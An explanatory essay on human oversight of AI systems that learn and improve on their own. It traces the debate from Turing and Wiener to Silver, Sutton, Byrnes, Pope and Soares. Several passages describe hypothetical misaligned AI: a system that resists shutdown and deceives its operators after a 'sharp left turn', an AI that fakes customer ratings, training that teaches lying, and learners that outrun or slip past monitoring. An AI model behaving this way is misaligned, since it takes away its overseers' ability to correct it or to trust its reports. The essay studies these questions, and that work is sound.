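# Human oversight of AI systems that learn and improve on their own

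## Learning, supervision and legibility

Human oversight of an AI system is people's ability to know what the system is doing and how it is changing, and to correct or stop it in time. Ordinary software stays as its programmers wrote it, so overseers can examine a fixed object. A learning system changes with data and experience, so an inspection that was accurate last month may be out of date. Oversight is even harder when learning is autonomous, meaning that the system keeps improving without people supplying data, judgments or corrections. Some builders hope to run such learning as a set-and-forget process, which people start and then leave alone. Researchers disagree about whether this can work and, separately, whether it can be safe.

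### A program that learns checkers

A program that plays checkers has most of the parts that matter. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, described the kind that the computer company IBM had developed, where the engineer Arthur Samuel wrote the best-known example. The simplest version rates each legal move on a few factors, such as the pieces it gains or loses and the mobility of the pieces that remain. Each factor has a weight, a number that sets how much the factor counts. The program plays the move with the highest total:

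score = (weight of pieces × pieces gained) + (weight of mobility × mobility gained) + …

Suppose the weights are 2 for pieces and 1 for mobility. A capture that wins one piece but loses three units of mobility scores 2 − 3 = −1. A quiet move that gains one unit of mobility scores 1, so the program plays the quiet move. If the weight of pieces rises to 5, the capture scores 5 − 3 = 2 and the program captures instead, even though nobody has changed its code.

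To learn, the program stops playing from time to time and goes through the record of past games to find the weighting that best fits the wins as opposed to the losses and draws, then resumes play with the new weights. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them. They remained clumsy in the endgame because most used one strategy throughout, and a strategy suited to a crowded board works badly on a nearly empty one. Learning systems in general face a broader version of this problem, called distribution shift, in which the situations a system meets differ from those in which people trained or tested it.

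The learning algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and people usually write it. The learned content is what that procedure produces. In the checkers program this is a handful of weights, while in other systems it also includes stored memories, concepts and habits. Legibility is how well people can read and correctly understand either one. Both are easy to read in the checkers program, since each weight belongs to a factor that a person chose and named. A large neural network's learning algorithm may fit on a page, but its learned content includes billions of weights connecting layers of simple arithmetic units, and no programmer gave any single weight a meaning.

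Alan Turing drew this distinction in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, when answering the objection that a learning machine is a paradox because a machine's rules of operation cannot change. He agreed that the rules describing how the machine reacts to any history are fixed, but said that learning changes more modest rules with only "an ephemeral validity". He suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In present terms, the fixed rules are the learning algorithm and the short-lived ones are learned content.

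A learner also needs some standard of success. A reward function is a rule that scores a system's behavior or internal states and so steers what the system learns to pursue. For checkers, it might give 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Reinforcement learning is trial and error guided by such a score. The system acts and receives a score, and the algorithm makes whatever led to a high score more likely next time. Turing described almost the same process in terms of rewards and punishments, adding that it does not presuppose any feelings in the machine.

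Turing also saw the drawback, which is that a pupil taught only through rewards and punishments cannot receive more information than the number of them the teacher gives. A child who had to learn a poem that way would be punished many times. A human teacher's patience therefore limits how much a machine can learn from human rewards. Learning checkers has no such limit, because the rules determine the result of every game the computer has time to play.

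The score may not match the purpose behind it. Wiener imagined a bottle factory that its owner had programmed for maximum productivity. The owner could go bankrupt with a stock of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

### Three meanings of "unsupervised"

In textbooks, "unsupervised learning" means learning from data that people have not labeled with correct answers. In arguments about oversight, "unsupervised" can mean at least three things: that people did not label the data, that they do not approve each step, or that they do not understand the result. Any one of these can be true of a system without the others.

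The checkers program learns without human labels because the rules of the game determine who won. Such rules are an external checker, a source of reliable verdicts outside the learner, as are proof checkers and software tests. Language models now learn from external checkers too, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As the critic Eryk Salvaggio (2026) describes it in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a model writes out an attempt at a problem, an automatic test marks the answer right or wrong, and further training makes text like the successful attempts more likely. People may still have written the problems. Where no external checker exists, a learner working without people would need discernment, its own sense of whether an idea is plausible and coherent.

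Almost no learning system requires a person to approve each change to its weights, even when people supplied every label, because a training run makes far more changes than anyone could review. When people do approve changes, they usually approve many at once, such as by deciding to release a new version.

People can label a system's training data and approve every update without understanding why the system behaves as it does. For example, a programmer could train a checkers network on positions that experts had marked with the best move, and approve each new version before it played a match, based only on its win rate. The programmer would still not be able to say why the network played as it did. By contrast, nobody labels the positions or approves the adjustments in a program like Samuel's, yet anyone can read the short list of weights it produces.

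These absences call for different remedies. More labelers will not make a network legible, and a better tool for reading weights will not by itself slow down a process that changes them every second. Testing also cannot simply replace reading. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied any observer who had only the answers to learn enough from them to predict the program's reply to an untried number. The builders of a large network know their learning algorithm as Turing knew his program, but their knowledge of what the network has learned is much closer to the observer's.

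Scalable oversight methods let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems, often with help from AI. They are meant for work that the supervisors could not judge unaided.

### Three kinds of self-improvement

"Self-improvement" is an equally loose term. In their survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define it as a process that runs without ongoing human annotation or correction and in which each round builds on the results of the one before. Their definition allows outside components, such as teacher models and verifiers, provided that the loop runs automatically once people have started it. Salvaggio asks what the "self" is, and cites a technical paper's argument that every improvement loop amounts to a claim that some signal can replace human judgment. It is therefore useful to ask which signal replaces that judgment in any proposed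 loop, and how good the signal is.

In the mildest kind of self-improvement, a fixed learning algorithm generates its own training experience. For example, a checkers program plays thousands of games against itself and learns from the results. Later game-playing systems learned the same way. The weights change, but the procedure that changes them stays exactly as people wrote it.

Continual learning removes the boundary between training and use. A checkers program that learns continually would keep adjusting its weights during matches with the public, so the version in play would soon differ from the one its builders tested. Some adaptation during use leaves the weights unchanged. Yang and colleagues distinguish improvement in a model's internal capabilities from adaptation by agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools) through memory and feedback. An agent that keeps notes in plain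 English may improve a good deal without changing its weights, and its overseers can at least read the notes.

Recursive self-improvement is AI improving the process that builds AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. The checkers equivalent would be a program that rewrote its own reweighting procedure, or designed a successor with a better one. AI already does part of this work. Salvaggio notes that in May 2026 the AI company Anthropic credited its model Claude with 80% of the company's merged code. The important change for oversight is that a machine would produce the learning algorithm. People could then lose the one part of the system that they had written and could read.

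*Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford thesis by Zitong Yang (2026), offers a definition to compare all three against. It defines such an AI as one that, once created, can improve itself autonomously and continually, and do so better than its human creators could improve it. The formal version assumes a neural network system that stores knowledge in its weights and is created in an expensive initial phase called pretraining. The system must then have three properties. First, it keeps acquiring new knowledge in its weights after pretraining, without catastrophically forgetting what it could already do. Second, it generates its own training signal, and learning from that signal brings gains beyond those from existing human-generated signals. Third, it determines for itself which learning algorithm to use.

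| | New knowledge in the weights after pretraining | Own training signal | Own choice of learning algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed algorithm, self-generated experience | Yes, if the process continues after pretraining | Yes | No |
| Continual learning in use | Yes, unless only a separate memory changes | Sometimes; users or the outside world may supply it | Not required |
| AI that redesigns itself or its successor | Not required; the gain may go to a new system | Not required | Yes, where the redesign covers the learning algorithm |

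No kind has all three properties automatically, and the thesis tests them one at a time. To test knowledge acquisition, Zitong Yang expanded a small set of documents into a large synthetic set and continued a model's training on it. GPT-4 wrote the synthetic text, and because it was far stronger than the model being trained, this raised the suspicion that the weaker model had merely copied the stronger one.

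The experiment on training signals therefore excluded outside teachers. A model learned how documents in a fixed collection relate to one another, used this to write new documents, and trained on the old and new documents together. At a size of 3 billion weights, this produced about 43% of the improvement in question-answering accuracy that a model gained from access to 20 times as much unique human text. At 6 billion weights, it produced 58%.

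To choose the algorithm, language models proposed research ideas, an automated system coded and ran them, and the results guided the next round of proposals. The two tasks were to raise a small model's accuracy on mathematics problems and to cut the time a small language model needed to reach a set prediction error. People had chosen the tasks and the measures, so this search had an external check from the start.

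The definition does not include legibility. A system with all three properties could be readable throughout, and an ordinary network that never changes after release may be opaque even though it has none of them.

### Turing, Wiener, Samuel and Good

People worried about such systems before any existed. In 1950, Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict the pupil's behavior to some extent. Turing thought this would apply most strongly to the later education of a machine of well-tried design. In ordinary computing, by contrast, people aim to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing raised the point to answer people who held that a machine can do only what its users know how to order it to do, and did not treat it as a danger. Turing's plan also kept a person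 in the outer loop. An experimenter would build one "child machine", see how well it learned, and then try another, with the experimenter's judgment taking the place of natural selection. Turing's tone was darker by 1951. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas by Muehlhauser (2012), quotes Turing's expectation that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and at some stage take control.

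Wiener allowed that people may in principle be able to understand, sooner or later, the behavior of any machine they can build. But he worried that they might understand it only long after the machine had finished its task, too late for their criticism to prevent anything. He compared the overseer's position to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may be sound but the patient cannot stand because they no longer sense the position of their body. An off switch lets people stop a machine, but they still need to know in time that they should use it.

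Samuel replied in *Science* that September. In the passages reproduced in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will and held that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to show are the programmer's own, or subsidiary ones derived from these by rules the programmer specified. This is right about the learning algorithm, since every weight in the checkers program followed from Samuel's procedure and the games it processed. But a programmer need not know what follows from his rules, and one who loses to his own program has not foreseen its moves. Denying that machines have a will also does not answer Wiener's point about speed, since his bottle factory ruins its owner without having a will.

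Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and said that one of the field's two main approaches aimed at a complete understanding of the intellectual processes involved. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) still judged Wiener's fears "largely unjustified", though he granted that recent progress in computer hardware would have greatly increased them. The good record of the computers of 1981 supported his view, but few of them learned anything, so that record is weak evidence about machines that do.

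The statistician Irving John Good added the idea of recursive improvement, which Muehlhauser traces to 1959. Good's 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He favored building one, and the paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on doing so early, although he later concedes that it is uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative.

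Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn by positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He thought his own theory of the brain would partly explain its behavior, but declined to guess the principles behind the machines it would go on to design. He wrote that the first machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Overseers would then depend on the machine for their knowledge of how to control it, and would need some other way to find out whether what it told them was true.

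## The view that learning can outrun its overseers

Good's ultraintelligent machine would improve by designing a successor. Several researchers now describe a learner that would improve just by running for longer, without having to redesign anything, and would do so faster than people could check. David Silver and Richard Sutton welcome the prospect. Silver developed the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Sutton, his former teacher, is a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Each now runs a company that aims to build such learners. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, shares much of their account of learning but is mostly pessimistic about the outcome.

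### Learning from experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue that AI cannot get much further by imitating people. They wrote that in mathematics, coding and science, developers had used most of the human data that could improve a strong system, or soon would. That data also does not contain new theorems or technologies. A fixed procedure for making synthetic data does not help for long, because an improving learner outgrows it. A learner's own experience remains useful as it improves, because a stronger learner can attempt harder tasks.

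Proponents of this view cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more, or about 1,000 for every human one, using a formal proof checker.

Human judgment also limits a learner. An expert who rates an action before seeing its results can reward only what the expert already recognizes as good, a limit that Silver and Sutton call an "impenetrable ceiling". Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, gives a well-known example from AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Experts commenting on the second game were sure that the program's 37th move was a mistake. It proved to be a key to winning the game, but human raters might have marked it down. People know the experts were wrong only because Go has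 an external checker. In law or economics, people might be unable to tell a brilliant move from a blunder for years.

Silver and Sutton would replace such ratings with grounded rewards, which measure the consequences of an action. A cooking assistant would learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, instead of from an expert's opinion of the recipe. A language tutor could learn from exam results, and a system that designs materials could learn from measured strength. People would still choose the goals. A neural network would take in the learner's dealings with the user and the environment, and turn them into one number:

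reward = f(exchanges with the user, measurements from the environment)

For a user who wants to get fitter, f might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The learner changes its behavior to raise the reward, while the user's occasional reports of satisfaction adjust f itself. If a device measured heart rate once a minute and the user reported once a week, the system would receive 525,600 measurements and 52 reports in a year, or about one report for every 10,000 measurements.

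They also expect learners to stop reasoning in human terms. They write that a system trained on the thought of 1,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in theistic terms, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. They think more efficient languages of thought surely exist and that a learner could discover them. Overseers would then lose reasoning written in ordinary language, which is one of the few things they can read in today's models.

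Constantin (2026) reported in July, in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, that Sutton had left the programmer John Carmack's company, Keen, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Sutton founded Oak Lab with a former student, Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview with both founders, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that he finds it odd to expect expertise from a language model whose weights never change in use.

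Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis. The world contains many other agents, so it is far more complex than any one of them. An agent can therefore only approximate the world, and has to keep adjusting its approximation to the part it has reached. Javed argues that human experts cannot prepare data for every part in advance, and wants to "remove the humans from the loop". For a drone to navigate by echolocation, he says, either experts must first work out what data it needs or the drone must learn from its own flights.

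The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new destroys what a network already knew. Sutton calls this "totally curable". His remedy gives every weight its own step size, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives. It also keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then shows which are useful. *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of Sutton's design, describes a system that also continually creates its own abstractions. Sutton thinks nobody can specify the right abstractions beforehand, because they depend on the world the agent is in. All this is still a research program. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning within a couple of years, and Javed concedes that a trillion-parameter mind running on 20 watts is impossible with current technology.

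Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 and has committed itself to reinforcement learning (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). In WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, Silver describes systems that could learn "forever, without limit" and predicts that companies relying on language models will fail to build superintelligence. He says that a language model released among people who thought the Earth was flat would go on believing this, even while improving its own code, unless it could interact with the world.

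Later events count somewhat against that prediction. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, so the language-model approach can produce knowledge that people did not have. This counts less against the 2025 essay, whose examples already include language models trained by reinforcement learning.

### The optimists on safety

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from experience will increase some risks, though they also expect some safety benefits. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and agents that move away from human data and human ways of thinking may be harder to interpret. A learner could outrun its overseers under these two conditions.

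One argument for letting a system learn is that it can then adapt to its surroundings, which a fixed system cannot do. It could work around broken hardware, or notice that its behavior is distressing people and change it. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on the learner's goal. A system whose goal is to reduce signs of distress can stop causing distress or can keep people from showing it. Skill at working around broken hardware could also help a system get around a restriction.

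Silver and Sutton also argue that people could correct a bad reward function as they go. In their example, an AI maximizes paperclip production, and signs of human concern would change its reward before it consumed the Earth's resources. People similarly correct one another's goals when they see someone gaming a system, although Silver and Sutton add that this guarantees nothing. The correction also has to come in time, and Wiener worried in 1960 that it might not.

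Finally, they suggest that the physical world may slow self-improvement. A drug designed with AI, for example, still needs trials, which take time. This limit matters in medicine but is weak in mathematics and software, where results can be checked almost at once. Such fast checking helped AlphaProof produce 100 million proofs.

Silver's current plans would further weaken this limit on the pace of learning, because Ineffable Intelligence intends to train agents in simulations. Silver told WIRED that simulations should help with safety because builders can watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones. But Sutton told Sequoia Capital that any simulation is "microscopic" compared with the real world. If Sutton is right, good behavior in a simulation is limited evidence of how an agent will behave in the real world, where it will meet situations its builders did not think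 to simulate.

Sutton objects to much of the safety debate. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* reports a talk in which he described calls to pause AI, to align it with people's goals and to limit its computing power as attempts at centralized control. He prefers "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit, though he admits that humans are often bad at cooperating. When interviewers at Sequoia Capital asked whether humans would become irrelevant, Sutton said they would not and predicted a more exciting world for them. Neither founder described how people would supervise the system.

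Sutton acknowledged a problem that supervision would normally solve. People correct a language model's knowledge during training, then freeze the model so that its knowledge stays correct. A mind that keeps changing needs something else to keep it organized, or it may start "drifting off into crazy land". Sutton called solving this problem Oak Lab's biggest ambition.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

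Steven Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" Discourse*, asks readers to imagine locking a group of mathematicians in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, although nobody has given them new data. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess, improves without new data too, but it has a built-in simulator that shows who has won. Proof checkers now provide similar feedback to AI systems that work on formal mathematics, by showing whether a proof is valid. The mathematicians have neither a simulator nor a proof checker, and their predecessors built modern mathematics without such tools.

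According to Byrnes, this kind of progress requires generating ideas, selecting the good ones, and accumulating them so that later ideas can build on them. Evolution does this with genetic variations, and science does it with theories. Generation without selection produces a lot of nonsense, and Byrnes gives the example of the misleading AI-made pictures that have filled image searches. Without accumulation, the mathematicians could not build on their earlier work.

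Selection can use new evidence from outside, such as the result of an experiment or game, and it can use discernment, which for Byrnes includes a feel for elegance. Evolution relies entirely on outside evidence, pen-and-paper mathematics relies almost entirely on discernment, and most research needs both. Byrnes compares evidence to fuel and discernment to the engine and steering wheel, because a scientist needs discernment to decide which experiment is worth running and what its result means.

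This affects what overseers should measure. Byrnes is responding to a 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, in which the researcher Quintin Pope suggested that an AI might advance very quickly by gathering new data, for example by running biology experiments at great speed. Byrnes takes this to imply that people could track how far an AI had gone beyond human knowledge by counting its experiments and training runs, an idea he calls "complete nonsense". Scientists differ enormously in how much they learn from the same amount of measurement, and Byrnes reports that useful results in neuroscience often come from reanalyzing published papers. An AI with good discernment could make discoveries in the same way, without running new experiments. If so, the physical brake that Silver and Sutton describe would be weaker than it looks.

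In Byrnes's view, the AI models publicly available when he wrote did not have all three parts to any significant degree. They could recognize an implausible idea, but they kept the correction only for the length of a conversation, whereas a person can permanently discard a rejected belief. People therefore did much of the selecting, and nearly all of the accumulating, for the models. Javed made the same distinction in 2026 between giving a model more context and changing its weights.

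### Discernment and Pope's condition

Pope wrote that any learner working alone must be "better able to tell the difference between its own good and bad outputs" than to produce good ones. It can then write many answers, score them and train on the best.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose a learner writes 100 answers, of which 20 are right. It accepts 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones, which gives it 16 right answers and 16 wrong ones. Its original answers were 20% right, and the ones it trains on are 50% right. More generally, if p is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers it accepts, and b the share of wrong answers it accepts, then:

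share right after selection = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

This is larger than p whenever a is larger than b. A learner with poor judgment can therefore still improve, as long as its judgment is better than chance. If a and b are equal, selection changes nothing, no matter how many answers the learner writes.

The example also shows the limit of a fixed judge. The judge accepts some wrong answers, and training on them produces more like them. As the mistakes that are easy to catch disappear, b rises toward a and progress stops.

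Byrnes accepts Pope's condition as part of the explanation but thinks it misses the most important fact, that discernment itself improves with practice. People who spend years on mathematics get much better at telling, without a proof checker, which ideas are plausible and important. Byrnes borrows an example from essays by a mathematician who writes as JonahS. Alexander Grothendieck, who rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics, felt clumsy beside colleagues who picked up new ideas easily. On this account, his great strength was a sense of which concepts were right.

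One way this might happen is that each accepted result gives the learner more to check new ideas against. But the learner will also check new ideas against any mistakes it has accepted. Mistakes are unusually easy to expose in mathematics, because a false step may lead to a contradiction, and anyone can test a conjecture about numbers by working out a few cases. The mathematicians in the building also criticize one another's work, and they have years of training in a subject from which earlier generations had already removed many errors. Their success shows that a group can learn a great deal without new data, but it is weaker evidence that a learner could do so in subjects where errors are caught less reliably.

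Byrnes himself has a cynic raise a similar objection, that fields without abundant outside evidence, such as moral philosophy, macroeconomics and military strategy, are the ones that seem to make little progress. He finds "a kernel of truth" in this but thinks it much too strong. In a footnote, though, he gives a reason to take it seriously. Experiments let scientists who are right defeat colleagues who will not listen. Without experiments, he says, bad philosophical ideas never die, and the people who hold them can hire others who agree until the whole field drifts. A million copies of one AI with the same blind spot might drift in the same way. Experiments are needed to find out whether present systems have discernment that improves.

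### A hundred million judgments a second

If a learner's own judgment is unreliable, people might make the judgments for it. Byrnes has worked through this idea for what he calls brain-like AI, which learns roughly the way he thinks the human brain does. A large part of the system learns a model of the world and produces thoughts. A much smaller part, which people would mostly write by hand, scores those thoughts and so shapes the goals the system develops. The proposal is to replace the smaller part with a person.

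Byrnes assumes that a system running at human speed has about 10 thoughts a second. That is already too many for one person to grade. He expects such systems to run at 10 to 100 times human speed, and millions of copies to exist soon after the first. At the low end of that range, with one million copies:

10 thoughts a second × 10 times human speed × 1,000,000 copies = 100,000,000 judgments a second

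If each judgment took one second, 100 million people would have to work at once, or 300 million in three shifts. At 100 times human speed, it would take ten times as many people. The estimate of 10 thoughts a second is only a guess, but the proposal would be unworkable even at one thought every 10 seconds, because people would still have to make a million judgments a second.

More graders would not help if they could not understand what they were grading. Byrnes compares the task to judging how the chess champion Magnus Carlsen is doing in a game from a data dump of the connections in his brain. A brain-like AI's thoughts would be patterns of activity in a huge learned model, and many would use concepts that the system had invented. Javed says in the interview with Sequoia Capital that elite athletes often have odd private terms for the exact things they do, and that an athlete who trains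 alone may have no words for them at all. Javed wants AI systems to form abstractions in the same way.

Graders would at least have an easier job if they looked at what the system did instead of what it thought. Byrnes objects that people can punish an AI only for the lies they catch, which may teach it to lie more skillfully. Other AI systems could do the grading, but then somebody has to make sure they are trustworthy.

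Byrnes also rejects the argument that people will stay in the loop because they are in it today, since they are there because current models depend on them. While that dependence lasts, he expects AI tools to make safety researchers perhaps 50% more productive. He argues that a tenfold gain would require systems that can select and accumulate ideas on their own, which are the systems the researchers would be trying to make safe.

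### No finished version to test

A continual learner keeps changing in use, so the results of tests done before release soon go out of date. Byrnes gives the example of a system with two beliefs that seem to conflict: that demand usually falls when prices rise, and that many studies find no job losses when governments raise the minimum wage. When the system works out how both can be true, it changes its model of economics and builds on the new version. An ordinary language model would do this by changing its weights during training, or by holding the new idea in its temporary state during use, whereas a continual learner would do it the same way in both cases.

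The number of versions also grows. Training a capable system is expensive and copying it is cheap, so Byrnes expects developers to make many copies, each of which would keep learning in its own job. Sutton and Javed expect the same. A test of the original would cover what the copies shared at the start, but not what each learned afterward.

Byrnes supports testing before release but does not think it can give high confidence. He says he has watched people all his life and can examine his own mind, yet has no idea what humanity will be like in the far future. An AI running a company would have to keep figuring things out in areas nobody could list beforehand, and any discovery could change its abilities or goals. Byrnes compares its developer to a new president who wants to stay honest. The president can give an accountant the passwords to every bank account, with orders to report anything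 suspicious, but cannot dictate his or her own desires five years from now.

Updating a model in batches is a slower form of learning that keeps training and use partly separate. Javed told Sequoia Capital that, as far as he understands it, the coding tool Cursor collects data from many users and then updates its autocomplete model in one batch. Each batch produces a distinct new version that a company could test before release. Javed considers this inefficient, because users who want to teach the model something particular must compete with everyone else's data.

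### Improvement without a better algorithm

Byrnes's argument concerns autonomous learning, which he treats as a separate way for a system to improve from AI that does AI research. He says humans have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, and in that time have gone from stone tools to nuclear weapons. Nobody gave them larger brains or better training. They learned more with the brains they had, and autonomous learning in AI resembles this. Language models, by contrast, had improved in the months before he wrote because people gave them more layers, new data and new training methods. If AI systems took over that work, they would resemble early humans who bred or engineered more intelligent children.

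The difference matters for oversight because the learning algorithm might never change. Its builders could read every line of it while the system learned one science after another. A rule requiring developers to report each new training run or larger model would catch AI that builds better AI, but it could miss a system that someone had started a year earlier and left to learn.

One reader replied to Byrnes that AI improves gradually because each gain requires much more computing power, so developers can learn from every generation of models before they build the next. Byrnes answered that this argument applies to a different kind of improvement, and that the learner he describes would improve without any increase in scale. He guesses that the transition will be more gradual than a single training run and may last a couple of years, though he expects people to waste that time.

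One weakness of the comparison with human history is that the human process was slow. A single AI running at ten times human speed would do ten years of thinking in a year, and its overseers might follow it about as well as a funding agency follows a productive laboratory. A million such copies would do ten million years of thinking in the same year, although much of that thinking could not start until other parts were finished. The claim that learning will outrun people therefore depends heavily on speed and copying, as well as on how the system learns.

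### How much depends on brain-like AI

Byrnes built much of his argument around brain-like AI, which nobody has yet made. Some of its steps apply far more widely.

| Step | Does it depend on brain-like AI? |
|---|---|
| Generation, selection and accumulation can produce open-ended progress | No. Evolution did this without understanding anything |
| Selection can work without an external checker | Partly. Human brains are the main evidence, and another design would have to show the same ability |
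| Every thought needs its own score | Yes. Other learners can receive one score for a whole attempt |
| People cannot read the thoughts | No, although reasoning written in plain English is easier to follow |
| There is no finished version to test | No. This is true of any system that keeps learning in use |

The third step matters less than it seems. If a learner received one score for every 1,000 thoughts, as a language model might when a test marks its complete solution to a problem, the million copies would still need 100,000 judgments a second. Any fast system that many people use will produce more work than humans can grade, whatever its design.

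The second step matters more. A learner without discernment depends on external checkers, so its overseers could look at the same verdicts and would know where to expect rapid progress. With discernment, a learner could improve in areas where its overseers had no independent way to tell whether it had improved.

### Oversight without grading every thought

The arithmetic shows that people could not supply the rewards for a learner of this kind, but overseeing it is a different task. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have saved the business with a weekly count of unsold bottles and a working off switch, without grading every decision the machine made.

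One reader pointed out to Byrnes that the parts of Magnus Carlsen's brain that supply rewards do not understand chess, yet they produced a champion. Overseers might likewise ask an AI to predict consequences they do understand, such as a plan's effect on the climate, and judge those. Byrnes revised his text to consider a scorecard of this kind, with entries for qualities such as honesty. He concluded that software might as well grade it, since people already know that honesty is good. People would then set the standard once, and the quality of the oversight would depend on how accurate the scores were.

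Overseers could also check thoughts at random, which would work better for some problems than others. If they read one thought in every million from the system in Byrnes's example, they would have 100 to read each second. At one minute per thought, this would take 6,000 people working at any one time, if they could understand what they read. They would soon notice a bad habit that affected 1% of all thoughts. But a single harmful plan that took 1,000 thoughts to form would have only about one chance in 1,000 of appearing in the sample. To catch it, overseers would need either to know where to look or to watch for when the system acts on its plans, such as by making payments or changing other computers.

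Byrnes grants that live supervision would make a larger difference than testing before release, but he doubts it is practical once the system has ideas and options that its supervisors have never considered. Checking actions works when people can recognize the harmful ones. The owner of the bottle factory knows what too many bottles look like, but might approve a business strategy based on a new theory of economics with no idea what the strategy would do.

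Developers also choose how fast the copies run and how many there are. A thousand copies running at human speed would produce 10,000 thoughts a second, one ten-thousandth of the figure in Byrnes's example. Their developer could stop them before each batch of learning took effect, so that people had time to find out what had changed. But this would give up much of what Silver and Sutton hope to gain, because the learner would have to wait for people again.

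## The view that people will stay involved and good motives will last

A learning system would not need to wait for people if they were going to take part in its learning anyway, or if a system with good motives would keep those motives. The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Beren Millidge have argued for optimism along these lines, and Steven Byrnes has replied to both. They disagree about whether a system's alignment (how closely its goals match the ones its builders intended) carries over to new situations as well as its abilities do.

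The optimists' case contains three separate claims:

- People will take part in nearly every step of discovery, so their preferences will keep up with what AI makes possible.
- It is easier to know what people want than to achieve it, so the preferences a system learns will reach beyond its present abilities.
- Progress is gradual enough for developers to learn from each generation of systems before they build the next.

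### The sharp left turn

The optimists are answering an argument by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares guessed that some team will eventually build an AI that works well far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He called this a "sharp left turn". He expects the system's abilities to carry over to the new fields but its alignment to fail there.

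He imagines a team called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations. The systems learn to pursue goals that operators describe in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to answer moral questions well. The team decides that alignment is easy. Then one system makes the turn. It still avoids wishful thinking, because that habit is useful everywhere. But it begins to resist shutdown, because it cannot achieve its goals if it is switched off, and to deceive its operators when that helps.

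According to Soares, many kinds of training teach the same lessons about thinking accurately, because those lessons help with almost any goal, but nothing comparable pulls a system toward the particular goals its builders intended. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "reality hits back" against a false belief, because the belief leads to wrong predictions and training then corrects it. A bad goal need not cause wrong predictions. Suppose one AI wants to serve customers and another wants high customer ratings. They may behave identically until they discover how to fake the ratings, and the second AI can then fake them without holding any false belief.

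Soares's main evidence is human evolution. He did not mean recursive self-improvement, since humans far surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Natural selection favored inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly an individual's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. It gave our ancestors hunger and sexual desire, which served genetic fitness well at the time. But people invented condoms, and when they came to understand genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as their goal.

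### Pope's objection to the evolution analogy

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap had a specific cause that AI development lacks. Animals learn throughout their lives, but what they learn dies with them, and only their genes reach the next generation. Humans got around this through culture. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

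2 updates a second × about 630 million seconds ≈ 1.2 billion updates

Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of this learning, that is equivalent to more than 100,000 updates per generation, while genetic evolution makes one. AI developers have no comparable amount of wasted learning to recover, because they already put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of training millions of small learners and deleting them. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, so other carmakers have nothing to learn from its failure.

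Pope also rejects the analogy when it is applied to goals. Each brain learns afresh, so ancient and modern humans resemble two systems that learned from different data. The worry about AI is that a single trained system will behave differently in a new setting, but no modern person grew up in the ancestral environment and then moved to this one.

Jan Kulveit (2023), in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, objected that Pope's account of evolutionary history was misleading. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, thought it "quite a leap" to discard evolution as evidence altogether because people can explain one development in it. A reader of Pope's essay asked why human abilities jumped again with farming, long after culture had begun.

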